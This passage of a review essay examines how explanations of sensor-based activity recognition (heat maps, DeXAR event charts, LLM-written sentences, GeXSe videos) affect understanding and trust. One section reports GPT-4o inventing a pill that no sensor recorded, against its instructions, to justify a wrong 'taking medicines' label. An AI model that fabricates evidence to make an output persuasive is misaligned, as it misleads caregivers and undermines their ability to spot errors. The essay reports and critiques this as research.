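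Players agreed with one of the model's suggestions 86.7% of the time in games where they used the sliders, compared with 77.1% in other games, but using the sliders did not significantly improve their choice of moves. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that interaction can lead to over-trust.

Heat maps may have helped the dermatology specialists. Those with heat maps diagnosed 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). *SketchXplain* (2026) explored skin images for non-specialists, using sketches that highlight warning signs of melanoma such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The study collected participants' impressions but did not include a scored test, because most people would need a lot of training to recognise these signs. Camera images are therefore easy to read only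 when they show something familiar.

### Heat maps on real objects

A heat map on a photograph is fixed, so the viewer cannot see what would happen if the object moved or the light changed. Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, built an augmented-reality system that removes this limit. The user wears a headset whose camera sends images to an object detector. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, calculates which parts of the image contributed to a chosen label. The headset then draws red points at those places on the real objects, updating them about four times a second.

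Someone looking for a can of beans might see red points on the beans and also on a can of pet food with a similar label. They can walk round the shelf or cover the pet food with a hand and see whether the points and the detection change. This way, a non-expert could test a guess about the model without knowing how it works.

However, no study has tested the augmented reality system with non-experts. Stanescu and colleagues compared it with heat maps on recorded photographs, with 16 people who all had experience with machine learning. Thirteen preferred augmented reality, although it took more effort, with an average workload score of 8.02 compared with 6.19 for the photographs. Trust scores hardly differed (3.59 and 3.72). One participant's trust fell "because I discovered more problems", as it should when an inspection tool reveals problems. The study did not test comprehension, and Stanescu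 and colleagues leave open how much novices would understand and how much help they would need.

### Wrong conclusions from correct explanations

People can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude something it does not support. *Explanation Navigator* gives the clearest evidence of this, although it used data about credit applicants, not sensor data. Its 316 participants answered questions about charts explaining a model's score for one applicant, and each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who saw a chart of each factor's contribution, without further help, got 67.6% of the questions right when the chart contained the answer. When it did not, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time.

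Interviews with nine other people showed how they misread the charts. Four of them treated a factor's negative contribution as advice about which way to change it. One reasoned that three factors "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart does not support this, because a value can also lower the score by being too high. All nine looked at curves showing how the score would change with each factor. They tried to judge from features such as slope or shape which factors had mattered most to the current score, but the curves do not show this. All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others. Further charts did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some participants took those charts as confirmation.

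Viewers can easily make similar mistakes with heat maps because the maps leave so much unexplained. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, even researchers disagree about what a heat map is for and which of a user's questions it should answer. A viewer who sees colour on a dog's ears may conclude that the classifier recognises all dogs by their ears, or that it would fail if the ears were hidden. The map supports neither conclusion, since it covers only one photograph and the classifier might be able to recognise the dog from its muzzle alone.

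### When people cannot read the signal

No study here gave the same people heat maps on both photographs and sensor signals, so it is uncertain which of these mistakes would carry over to signals. People would probably still generalise from one case, because doing so does not depend on being able to read the input. A phone user who sees one peak marked in a window labelled "walking" could easily take that peak as the sign of walking in general. This mistake may be harder to correct than with photographs, because most people can picture a dog whose ears are hidden, but few can picture how walking looks on an accelerometer plot when the phone is in a bag.

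The mistake of reading a contribution as advice could also carry over from camera images to sensor data, and with health data it could do harm. If a heat map marks a low stretch of a heart trace as evidence against "normal", a patient may conclude that a higher reading would be healthier. The map shows only that this stretch lowered the model's score for "normal".

The rule of trusting the most sensible-looking map would probably change for unfamiliar signals. People can use what they know about dogs or playing cards to judge whether a highlight on a photograph makes sense, but with an unfamiliar signal they may rely on whatever stands out, such as the spikes in an ECG.

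People also name what a heat map marks on a photograph, such as "the ears" or "the snow". The name may be wrong, but they can test this guess on the next picture. A stretch of an unfamiliar signal has no everyday name, which may be why some participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues mentioned only the coloured areas. Captions such as "heel strike" or "missing P wave" might give people something to test, as the list of concepts did for the Blackjack players. However, a player can see at once that a total is wrong, whereas most patients could not check a caption themselves.

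## Smart-home activity shown as an event chart

Many smart-home sensors detect events with everyday names, such as "fridge door open", whereas stretches of an acceleration signal have no such names. A chart of an activity can therefore show the evidence for it in words anyone understands. Researchers at the University of Milan built two systems on this idea. *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) explains the label for a single time window. *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers* (Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues, 2022) presents DeXAR++, which explains a whole activity with one chart. The intended users include caregivers and doctors who monitor older people at home for early signs of cognitive decline.

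### From sensor events to a semantic image

Both systems assume the resident lives alone. Magnetic switches detect when doors and drawers open, smart plugs when appliances are running, and pressure mats when someone sits down. The resident also wears a smartwatch.

Software first turns the readings into states, which are named events with a start and an end. If the switch on the fridge turns on at 11:02:05 and off at 11:02:09, the software records "fridge door open" for those four seconds. Watch readings can't be translated this directly, so a small neural network sorts them into moving hands and still hands. Arrotta's doctoral thesis, *Neuro-Symbolic AI Approaches for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, reports an F1 score of about 0.99 for this network. But the data had no labels for hand movements, so the researchers used a clustering program to sort the readings into two groups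 and named the groups themselves. The score therefore shows only that the network can reproduce those groups.

A semantic image shows the states as a grid with one row for each type of state and one column for each second. A cell is white if the state was active in that second and black otherwise. One example in the thesis covers 16 seconds. The resident is in the kitchen for the first two seconds and then in the dining room. Their hands are moving from second 3 to second 14, and a dining chair is in use from second 7. A separate block at the right edge holds up to two earlier activities, in this case "cooking a hot meal".

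A convolutional network classifies this grid as it would a photograph and outputs "eating". A network that used the raw readings had an F1 score about 4% higher, but every cell in the grid has a meaning that a person can put into words.

Most rows also record what a sensor detected. The exceptions are the hand movements, which a model estimates, and the earlier activities, which are the classifier's previous outputs. If the classifier labels setting the table as cooking, that error becomes part of the evidence for the next label.

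### Three ways to mark the evidence

The researchers compared three methods of colouring the cells that mattered: Grad-CAM, LIME and Model Prototypes. The last requires a specially designed network that, during training, learns a set of typical images called prototypes. The network compresses each new image and classifies it by its distance from the prototypes. It learned 500 prototypes for the main data set.

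To make a heat map from prototypes, the software finds the six prototypes closest to the new image. It then gives each white cell in the image a relevance equal to the fraction of those prototypes in which the same cell is bright. A cell that is bright in three of the six, for example, has a relevance of 0.5.

For the label "eating", Grad-CAM gave most weight to the dining room and the earlier cooking, LIME marked only the earlier cooking, and Model Prototypes marked the dining room and, less strongly, the chair. Grad-CAM and LIME were applied to the same network, but only Grad-CAM marked the dining room. A caregiver would probably find LIME's explanation the least convincing, because people do not always eat what they have cooked. It could still accurately describe how the network produced the label.

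Relevance computed from prototypes measures how typical a cell is, which can differ from how much the cell affected the label. For example, Arrotta describes recordings from a real home in which a drawer that stayed open for a long time could end up in several prototypes, and then appeared as important evidence in many explanations, whatever the resident was doing. The method also compares the images second by second, so it can miss a match when the same event happens slightly earlier or later.

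### One explanation for a whole activity

Arrotta and colleagues give the example of Alice, who cooks lasagna from 11:00 to 12:30. If the classifier produces a label every 30 seconds, it labels her activity "preparing a hot meal" 180 times, and DeXAR explains each label separately. In their tests, each window of sensor data lasted 16 seconds and overlapped the next by 80%, so a new one started every 3.2 seconds. At that rate, cooking the lasagna would produce nearly 1,700 explanations. Consecutive explanations might be almost identical, each showing Alice in the kitchen with the stove on. A technician could use them to find a faulty sensor, but a daughter could not easily use them to check whether her mother cooked lunch.

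Longer windows don't solve the problem, because a window that covers several activities is harder to classify. Doctors may need to look at even longer periods. *X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) looks for changes in a resident's routines over time and explains them in sentences instead of charts.

DeXAR++ keeps the short windows, but groups consecutive ones with the same label and merges their explanations. It keeps a group only if enough of its labels are reliable. For the prototype network, at least two windows had to have a confidence above 0.75. This rule discarded 12.5% of the windows, and the network had misclassified 53.5% of those. Judging by its recall, the network misclassified about 10% of all windows, so the rule removed roughly two thirds of the errors.

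Of the activities that DeXAR++ then detected, 88.7% were correct, meaning that each had the right label in at least 90% of its windows. A detected activity can meet this criterion even if it covers only part of the real one. If the classifier labels one window "washing dishes" while Alice is in the middle of cooking lasagna, the group of cooking windows ends there and a new one begins. Her relatives would see two cooking sessions, and both would count as correct.

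The next step is to line up the heat maps within a group. For windows of w seconds with an overlap of ov, a group of n windows lasts

w + w × (1 − ov) × (n − 1) seconds.

Suppose ten 12-second windows with 75% overlap are all labelled "taking medicines". The first covers 12 seconds, and each of the other nine adds 3 seconds, the 25% that does not overlap the previous window. The activity therefore lasts 12 + 12 × 0.25 × 9 = 39 seconds. If the software placed the heat maps end to end, it would appear to last 120 seconds.

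Overlapping windows give several relevance values for the same moment. The tenth second of this activity is the tenth column of the first heat map, the seventh of the second, the fourth of the third and the first of the fourth. Suppose these four columns give "medicine drawer open" relevances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. DeXAR++ takes the highest value, 0.7, and keeps it if it reaches a threshold, say 0.5. Otherwise, it sets the relevance to 0. Averaging the values would have given 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the explanation would have left out the drawer.

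Using the highest value preserves short events that matter in only one window, but it also preserves flukes. The risk is greater for the earlier activities, because DeXAR++ takes their highest relevance across the entire group. In a 90-minute cooking session, one odd heat map out of nearly 1,700 could put "watching TV" among the reasons for the label "preparing a hot meal".

### The chart that users see

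The merged heat map is still technical, with a row for every type of state and a shade for every level of relevance. DeXAR++ therefore draws a simpler chart that includes only the states with some remaining relevance and shows when each occurred during the activity. The chart appears with a sentence generated from the same heat map. Arrotta and colleagues added the chart because sentences can be ambiguous about timing. For example, readers can't tell from "she sat down and the television was on" which happened first, but two bars on a time axis would show the order.

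The simplification was necessary because preliminary experiments with DeXAR had suggested that the full semantic images would only confuse users. But it also removes evidence that might have made a user doubt the label. If the resident was on the phone throughout but the call did not affect the network's prediction, the chart omits it, and a relative who reads the chart as a complete record would wrongly conclude that there was no call.

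### What 121 people thought of the explanations

Arrotta and colleagues recruited about 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which explanations people preferred. They used check questions to exclude bots and people who answered at random. Only 44% correctly answered a question about the purpose of the study, and the researchers kept 121 participants.

The activities came from MARBLE, a data set recorded from 12 people doing everyday tasks in a home equipped with sensors. Each survey participant saw 13 activities, one of each type, such as "taking medicines" and "watching TV". Every activity had three explanations, based on Grad-CAM, LIME and Model Prototypes, and participants did not know which method had produced each one. They graded each explanation from 1 ("absolutely not satisfying") to 5 ("completely satisfying").

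Prototype-based explanations received the best grades and those based on Grad-CAM generally the worst. Arrotta and colleagues published the grades only as a box plot, without averages or a significance test, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In two earlier surveys about DeXAR, with 84 and 63 participants, people also preferred the prototype-based explanations, and Grad-CAM came last.

This result resembles the popularity of similar heartbeats in the ECG survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues, but participants here never saw a prototype. They saw only the household events that the software had selected by comparing the new image with prototypes. Model Prototypes also used a different network from the other two methods. The two networks were about equally accurate but may have relied on different events, so some of the advantage could come from the network.

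The study leaves the main purpose of DeXAR++ untested. Arrotta and colleagues list among their contributions a user study showing that explanations of whole activities are better than explanations of single windows, but no participant graded both kinds. The researchers compared the new grades with those from the DeXAR survey, and they acknowledge that the result needs confirmation because the participants were different. Most people in the earlier surveys were aged 18 to 30 and were recruited through personal contacts, university mailing lists and social media, whereas 71% of those in the new study were over 30.

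The activities were also much shorter than the one in the lasagna example. The researchers who recorded MARBLE had shortened them artificially, and they lasted 50 seconds on average, compared with 30 minutes in recordings from a real home. Only a few events can happen in 50 seconds, so a chart of them might be far easier to read than one covering 90 minutes.

Participants graded the chart and the sentence together, so the grades do not show whether the chart itself helped. Participants also saw only activities that DeXAR++ had labelled correctly, so the grades show how much they liked explanations of correct labels, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. About one in nine of the activities DeXAR++ detected did not meet the researchers' criterion for a correct label.

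### A score for agreement with common sense

User surveys are slow and expensive, so the Milan researchers also wrote a program to score explanations. It uses a hand-made list of the states and earlier activities that could help explain each label. For "watching TV", the list includes "television on" but not "fridge door open", even though someone might open the fridge while watching.

For each state or earlier activity in an explanation, the program takes its highest relevance. Let P be the sum of these values for the states and activities that fit the label, and N the sum for those that do not. The score is (P − N) / (P + N), which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which gives P / (P + N), the share of the relevance that agrees with common sense. An empty explanation gets the lowest score.

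Suppose the explanation for "watching TV" gives "television on" a relevance of 0.9, "sitting on the couch" 0.8 and "fridge door open" 0.3. Then P is 1.7, N is 0.3 and the rescaled score is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85.

The table shows the average rescaled scores on MARBLE. DeXAR's scores are for single windows and those of DeXAR++ are for whole activities.

| Method | DeXAR, right labels | DeXAR, wrong labels | DeXAR++, right labels | DeXAR++, wrong labels |
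|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Prototypes | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

DeXAR++ scored 0.96 with prototypes, 0.85 with LIME and 0.80 with Grad-CAM across correct and incorrect labels combined. Participants also graded prototypes highest and Grad-CAM lowest, and Arrotta and colleagues conclude that the score correctly estimates how users perceive explanations. However, on recordings from a real home, people preferred the explanations based on prototypes even though DeXAR scored slightly higher with LIME.

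Even a score that predicted people's grades exactly would not measure faithfulness, because an explanation can score well by describing a sensible reason, whether or not the network used it. Suppose a network has learned to recognise "watching TV" from an open medicine drawer, because the resident who supplied the training data often left it open in the evening. A faithful heat map would mark the drawer and score close to 0, although a developer needs to know that the network relies on it. A program that ignored the network and always marked the television and the couch would score 1.

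This can happen when researchers raise the relevance threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the fridge and raise the score from 0.85 to 1, although the network would still have used the fridge as evidence. When Arrotta and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.5 for prototype-based explanations, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.96. They regard the removed cells as noise, and some surely were, but the score doesn't show whether a removed cell was noise or a bad reason that the network used.

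A deletion test could make this distinction, and semantic images suit such a test well. Unlike blanking part of an ECG, which creates a heartbeat that no patient could have, blanking the "stove on" row describes a home where the stove was off. If the network still outputs "preparing a hot meal", the stove was not necessary for the label. Arrotta and colleagues evaluated the explanations only with the common-sense score and the surveys. Kundu and colleagues call the evaluation of explanations a persistent challenge and note that more recent work emphasises faithfulness and stability.

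### Wrong labels with sensible reasons

Explanations that agree with common sense are especially risky when the label is wrong. With prototypes, DeXAR++ scored 0.91 on its wrong labels, higher than LIME scored on its correct ones. This was only 0.06 below the DeXAR++ score for correct labels, so a relative could hardly use the difference to tell a mistake from a correct detection. Arrotta and colleagues nevertheless see the lower scores for wrong labels as confirmation that the score works.

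The difference for LIME is 0.28, so its explanations might expose more mistakes, even though people liked them less. This is a guess, because no participant saw an explanation of a wrong label. It may also depend on the home. In the real-home recordings, prototype-based explanations scored much lower for wrong labels than for right ones. Arrotta considers this an advantage because an unconvincing explanation could alert users to a mistake.

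Some activities are hard to tell apart from the evidence alone. DeXAR often confused clearing the table with setting it, yet its explanations for "clearing table" scored well, because both activities involve the same rooms, drawers and movements. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) gives further examples of DeXAR's mistakes. When a person was watching television, DeXAR detected "taking medicines" because of repeated hand movements in the dining room, which sounds reasonable. When another person was cooking, it also detected "taking medicines", but because the person was on the living-room couch with the television on, an explanation that a careful reader might question.

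Later work by the Milan researchers has not settled whether users notice such mistakes. *GNN-XAR* (Fiori, Mor and colleagues, 2025) replaced the semantic image with a graph that links sensor events in order. A language model compared its explanations with DeXAR's and chose the new ones in 80% of cases for one home and 69% for another. *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024) had proposed this kind of automatic evaluation as an alternative to surveys. The language model had access only to the explanations, not the networks, so, like the common-sense score, it could assess only how reasonable they sounded. The comparison again covered only correct labels, and Fiori and colleagues call evaluating explanations for wrong labels "still an open problem".

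Arrotta suggests showing users how confident the classifier was and which expected events were missing. In one example, Alice is reading at her desk and the system detects "working". The closest prototype includes a running computer, because Alice usually works on one, but her computer is off. DeXAR's explanation omits this mismatch because it only considers events that occur in both the new image and the prototypes. An event chart could include an empty row labelled "computer on: expected but not detected". This would give a relative who knows nothing about the network a reason to doubt the label.

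## Smart-home activity explained in sentences

A sentence can present the same evidence from household sensors as an event chart. DeXAR++ displays both, but most other smart-home studies have used sentences alone. Unlike the DeXAR++ survey, one of these studies included the label without an explanation for comparison, so it could test whether an explanation made people more or less likely to believe a detection. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites some evidence in favour of words, from an experiment in which people judged the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with written explanations than with graphical ones.

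### Five statements about Pat

Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, asked 144 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine being remote caregivers for Pat, an elderly person with dementia. Each participant saw up to eight of Pat's activities, with five statements about each. One statement only repeated the label, such as "The activity is 'Bathing'". The other four added reasons from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LIME+, a variant of LIME.

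The recordings came from a real home with 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two temperature sensors. Each method selected the sensor readings that mattered most for the label, up to three, and a fixed template turned them into a sentence. For "leaving home", the SHAP sentence listed an open front door at 14:01, no movement in the living room 13 minutes later, and an open front door again a minute after that. LIME+ sentences also gave the duration of each reading.

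Participants chose the statement they preferred. They also rated how much they agreed with three claims: that the smart home had identified this activity correctly, that they were confident in its ability to track Pat's activity, and that it had justified the label adequately.

In 84.3% of cases, participants preferred one of the four explanations to the label alone. Das and colleagues call this a strong preference, but people choosing at random would have picked an explanation 80% of the time, because four of the five options were explanations. LIME was the least popular of the four, and none of the other three was a clear favourite.

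The ratings are more informative. Participants considered all four explanations a better justification than the label, as expected, since the label contains no reasons. SHAP and Anchors also gave them more confidence in the smart home's ability to track Pat. However, no explanation significantly increased their belief that the detection they were shown was correct, and LIME and LIME+ reduced it.

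Every detection in the survey was correct, so these doubts were mistaken. Das and colleagues blame poor wording. One LIME sentence explained "cooking" by a high temperature near the kitchen and, five minutes later, a moderate temperature near the bathroom. But LIME, SHAP and Anchors all used the same template, so the choice of evidence probably mattered more than the wording. LIME's sentences mentioned temperature more often and movement less often than those from the other two methods. If the network did use the bathroom temperature to detect cooking, the sentence was faithful and gave people a fair reason to doubt the label, even though the label was correct.

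Researchers need to measure more than which explanations people prefer. Participants liked the LIME+ sentences about as much as the SHAP-based ones, but the LIME+ sentences made them doubt correct detections.

The survey also favored the system, because participants saw only activities for which all four methods' explanations had passed a check by the researchers beforehand. To pass, an explanation had to mention at least one sensor near the place where the activity normally happens. SHAP passed 92.2% of the time, Anchors 87.4% and LIME 64.1%. The paper calls the explanations that passed "accurate", by which it means sensible or credible. However, the network's average recall was 0.67, so it missed about a third of the occurrences of a typical activity. A caregiver who gained confidence from a few correct detections with sensible reasons may have ended up trusting the system too much.

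### Two ways to use a language model

Template sentences are stiff, and developers have to write new rules whenever they add an activity or a device. In a 2025 study, Fiori and colleagues tried two ways of having the language model GPT-4o write the explanations instead.

The first method, LLMExplainer, uses DeXAR for detection. Software lists the states that DeXAR marked as important with their start and end times, for example "The stove is on" from 15:00:55 to 15:01:11. GPT-4o receives this list and the label, but not the rest of the window, and writes an explanation for non-experts.

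The second method, LLMe2e, uses GPT-4o to detect the activity as well as explain it. The instructions describe the rooms, the monitored household items and the possible activities. GPT-4o then receives all the states in a window, reasons step by step, chooses an activity and writes a short explanation. LLMe2e needs no training data, which is a major advantage because labelled recordings from homes are scarce.

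LLMe2e was nearly as accurate as DeXAR. Its F1 score on the MARBLE data set was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for DeXAR, and it did slightly better in both homes of the UCI ADL data set. It was less accurate for activities that are hard to tell apart by common sense. It scored only 0.23 for setting the table, compared with 0.60 for DeXAR, which had learned from examples. Fiori and colleagues advise against using LLMe2e in homes that have mostly motion sensors. In one such home, it classified work as a kitchen activity because some of the many sensors that had detected movement were in the kitchen.

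The researchers recruited 366 people on Mechanical Turk who had no particular experience with activity recognition, and 247 remained after attention questions. Of these, 123 judged activities from MARBLE and 124 judged activities from one of the UCI homes. The researchers left out the other UCI home because its explanations were too simple. For each type of activity, participants saw one detection with three explanations, from DeXAR, LLMExplainer and LLMe2e, and rated each from 1 to 5.

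LLMExplainer received the best ratings for both data sets, followed closely by LLMe2e, and DeXAR's template sentences came last. As with DeXAR++, the researchers published only box plots and no significance test.

LLMExplainer and DeXAR explained the same label using the same sensor states, so the difference in their ratings must come from the text. Fiori and colleagues think people liked LLMExplainer's more convincing wording, which connected the sensor states to what the resident might be doing. For "eating", DeXAR reported repeated hand gestures, a chair in use at the dining table and less than a minute in the dining room. LLMExplainer added that the resident was probably using their hands to handle food and that people commonly eat in dining rooms. Its explanation was also longer, which may have impressed some participants regardless of the content.

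The survey included only correct detections, so it could not reveal the main drawback of more convincing text, which is that it can persuade users to accept a wrong label.

### A pill that no sensor recorded

Fiori and colleagues describe three wrong detections separately. In one, the resident was watching television, but their hand gestures in the dining room led DeXAR to detect "taking medicines". LLMExplainer generated an explanation that the hand movements suggested the resident was handling something, "such as a medicine bottle or a pill", and that people often take their medication in the dining room. The explanation's conclusion was that the evidence strongly supported the label.

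The smartwatch recorded hand movements but not what the hands were holding. The pill in GPT-4o's explanation came from the label it had to explain. The table shows the two methods' interpretations of hand movements under different labels. The first three explanations are from LLMExplainer and the last is from LLMe2e.

| Label | What the explanation made of the moving hands | What the resident was really doing |
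|---|---|---|
| Eating | Handling food | Eating |
| Taking medicines | Handling a medicine bottle or a pill | Watching television |
| Clearing the table | Using their hands for the task | Eating |
| Watching television | Using the television or a remote control | Preparing a hot meal |

The pill in the longer text adds no evidence because, like some video clips, it depends only on the label, but readers can easily mistake it for another observation. DeXAR's sentence gives two facts, moving hands and a dining room, and readers can see that these would fit many activities. The longer text seems to add a third fact, the pill, which fits only one activity.

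Another of the three errors is more worrying, because DeXAR's own sentence might have exposed it. The resident was cooking, but DeXAR's explanation for the wrong prediction, "taking medicines", cited the living-room couch and the television, which have little to do with medicine. LLMExplainer's explanation linked the two by adding that a television often indicates a relaxed environment where someone might take their medicines. A daughter who reads the second explanation may not call to check whether her father has taken his tablets.

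An explanation that people like better can increase over-reliance. A language model that has to justify a label can argue convincingly for a wrong label as well as a right one, so it raises people's confidence in both. Fiori and colleagues consider over-reliance the main risk of their methods, although they did not measure it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting an AI's answer caused over-reliance. People tended to believe plausible text without closely checking its accuracy or logic.

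Invented detail can also be hard to spot from the text alone. In another example in the paper, LLMExplainer explains "preparing hot meal" partly by about six seconds of hand movement, but the input printed with it lists only a stove that is on and presence in the kitchen. The printed input may be incomplete. A relative would see only the explanation and could not tell whether the sensors had recorded the hand movement.

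### Keeping the text to the evidence

Fiori and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to add inferences that the data did not directly support, but it mentioned the pill anyway. They think better instructions could still help. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might follow the instruction more closely, but it might also write more persuasive explanations of wrong labels.

They also suggest giving LLMExplainer all the states in the window, so that it can write a more factual explanation and make its own prediction. LLMe2e already receives the full window, and its explanations of wrong labels were shorter and seemed less convincing to the researchers. In all three published errors, LLMe2e also chose a different label from DeXAR, but it was right only once. In one case, it mistook watching television for "preparing a cold meal". A note that the two methods disagreed would have warned a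 relative in all three cases, even without a good explanation. How useful such a note would be depends on how often the methods disagree when DeXAR is right, which cannot be judged from three selected errors.

Another proposal is to leave out the time windows in which a resident moves from one activity to the next. Many errors happen then because the classifier has to choose an activity from its list even if none fits. Leaving out these windows would prevent some misleading explanations, but not those for errors in the middle of an activity.

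Finally, a second language model could check every reason in an explanation against the sensor data and estimate the risk of over-reliance. It might well flag the pill, which isn't in the data. It would be less useful for errors like DeXAR's mistaking eating for clearing the table, because the moving hands, the occupied chair and the presence in the dining room were all in the data and only the conclusion was wrong.

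*Show me the evidence* tested some explanations that gave reasons for the system's label and others that explained why the system was uncertain. For the resident in front of the television, an explanation of the uncertainty might be that hand movements in the dining room fit eating as well as taking medicines. A relative would then know what to check, but this explanation would probably get lower satisfaction ratings than a confident account of the resident taking a pill.

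### Language models in place of human raters

*Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could replace survey participants. The researchers gave the models the explanations from the two earlier DeXAR surveys, covering 61 windows. The models either picked the best explanation for each window or scored every explanation from 1 to 5. Like the survey participants, both models ranked prototypes first, LIME second and Grad-CAM last, although in one test GPT-3.5 scored prototypes and LIME almost equally.

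Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a matching order is limited evidence that the models judge as people do. The researchers also put considerable effort into the instructions and included a criterion inspired by their common-sense score. If they adjusted the instructions until the results matched these surveys, the agreement is even weaker evidence.

A language model can also favour an explanation because of details that the model itself added. Fiori and colleagues used a language model instead of a survey to compare GNN-XAR with DeXAR, and they published one of its judgements, on two explanations for "leaving home". In GNN-XAR's explanation, Bob had repeatedly approached the area between the dining room and the hall, and then the front door. In DeXAR's, he had only been near both. The model chose GNN-XAR's explanation, partly because such movements are typical of someone "gathering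 belongings or checking for keys". The order of events is useful information, so the choice may have been right, but neither explanation mentioned belongings or keys.

A newer test, *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model and asked about more than common sense. GPT-5.4 and 48 people rated four explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave the company. They rated each explanation on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. The correlation between the model's and the people's average ratings was 0.693 across the 32 pairs.

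The overall correlation will be high if the model and the participants both rate the same qualities highly, even when they disagree on which explanation is best. Some qualities do tend to get higher ratings than others, whatever the explanation. In the main part of the study, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity but only 2.89 for helping users decide what to do. Correlations for single qualities ranged from −0.894 for helping users decide to 1.000 for simplicity, but each was based on only four explanations, so they are very unreliable.

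GPT-5.4 was also a poor judge of faithfulness, at least by one measure. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.127). They correlated much more strongly (up to 0.749) with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Fleischhauer and colleagues note that part of the correlation with stability may arise because SHAP generally did better than LIME on both. They recommend language models for large-scale screening, alongside human evaluation.

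Using a language model in place of people is even harder in a test of comprehension. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, asked 38 people to decide which of two species an iris flower belonged to, using its measurements and either a LIME explanation, similar examples or no explanation. GPT-4o did the same task 38 times. People's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not vary significantly, even though it rated the explanations very differently. Its answers therefore could not show which explanations would help a person.

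Language models can help designers discard explanations that people are likely to find odd or confusing. But the surveys that the models' results match measure which explanations people like, and don't show which ones help people notice errors.

### A wristband that reports by chat

Written explanations can also accompany wearable sensors. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a screenless wristband for people in low- and middle-income countries, built from parts that cost less than 13 dollars. A WhatsApp chatbot explains the wearer's heart rate, blood oxygen, temperature and activity in plain language and answers questions about them. Twenty university students each used the system for four days, and their average score for "health data comprehension" rose from 3.05 to 3.60 out of 5.

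This was a self-rating from a survey before and after the four days, not a test with right answers. The paper's abstract calls the improvement significant, but the results include only averages and standard deviations. From these, a rise of 0.55 among 20 people would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the before and after ratings had a correlation of at least about 0.43.

The paper describes no control group either. Students who received plain numbers, or who simply paid attention to their heart rate for four days, might have reported the same gain. The chatbot also sent each student about 100 scheduled summaries, so they had frequent reminders to think about their health.

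Trust in AI also rose, from 3.25 to 3.80, although the heart-rate readings behind the explanations were rough. The system sends four seconds of raw signal at a time to a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimates the heart rate. In recordings from 22 other people, its average error was about 12 beats per minute. A common open-source algorithm had an average error of 22 beats and gave no reading for 30% of the recordings because the signal was too poor, while the language model always gave a reading.

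Ahsan and colleagues chose this because they believe gaps in the record undermine trust. But without a gap, a wearer reading a fluent message with a number in it can't tell that the evidence is weak. One student was shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate, and concluded, "My judgment is quite wrong." The average error was 12 beats per minute, so the reading may have been wrong instead.

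## GeXSe, which turns a detected activity into a video

GeXSe generates videos of detected activities without a camera in the home. Sun, Pai and colleagues (2023) of Rutgers University introduced it in *GeXSe (Generative Explanatory Sensor System)* and have since rebuilt most of it. A language model explaining a detection can mention a pill that no sensor recorded, but a video of the same event has to add far more, including a face and a room.

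The 2023 version of GeXSe used a home-made device that sensed activity in a room, and its videos showed people playing basketball, pouring water and shaving. The revised version uses motion sensors worn on the body, and one of its three data sets also includes heart-rate and temperature readings. It turns a single window of about three seconds of sensor data into a short clip of one activity, such as a person closing a dishwasher.

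### The encoder and its two losses

GeXSe has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is the sensor model, which takes a time window of sensor data and outputs a label and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the activity means. The decoder is a diffusion model that turns the embedding into a video clip at 24 frames per second.

The encoder analyses each window partly by frequency, because steps, pedal strokes and many other movements repeat at a regular rate. It learns its embeddings from XLNet, a language model from 2019. XLNet reads a written description of an activity and converts it into numbers, and the encoder learns to produce the same numbers from the sensor signal. Training minimises a combined loss, which measures how wrong the encoder's two outputs are:

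L = α × L_repr + β × L_class

L_class is the cross-entropy of the label. For one window it equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the encoder gave to the correct activity. The loss is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so it is largest when the encoder gives nearly all the probability to wrong activities. L_repr is the mean squared error between the encoder's output and XLNet's embedding. For example, if XLNet's embedding were just (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder's output were (0.4, 0.4), L_repr would be (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. Real embeddings are much longer. The weights α and β set how much each error counts.

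L_class trains the encoder to identify the activity. L_repr trains it to represent the activity in a form that the decoder can use, because Sun and colleagues trained the decoder on activity videos paired with embeddings of their descriptions. The same decoder can then work with any sensor for which someone trains an encoder. This saves a lot of computation, since a video model takes far more of it to train than a model of sensor signals. But the decoder's training included no sensor data, so its depiction of "ascending stairs" is based entirely on videos of different people and stairs.

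### Two doors, one clip

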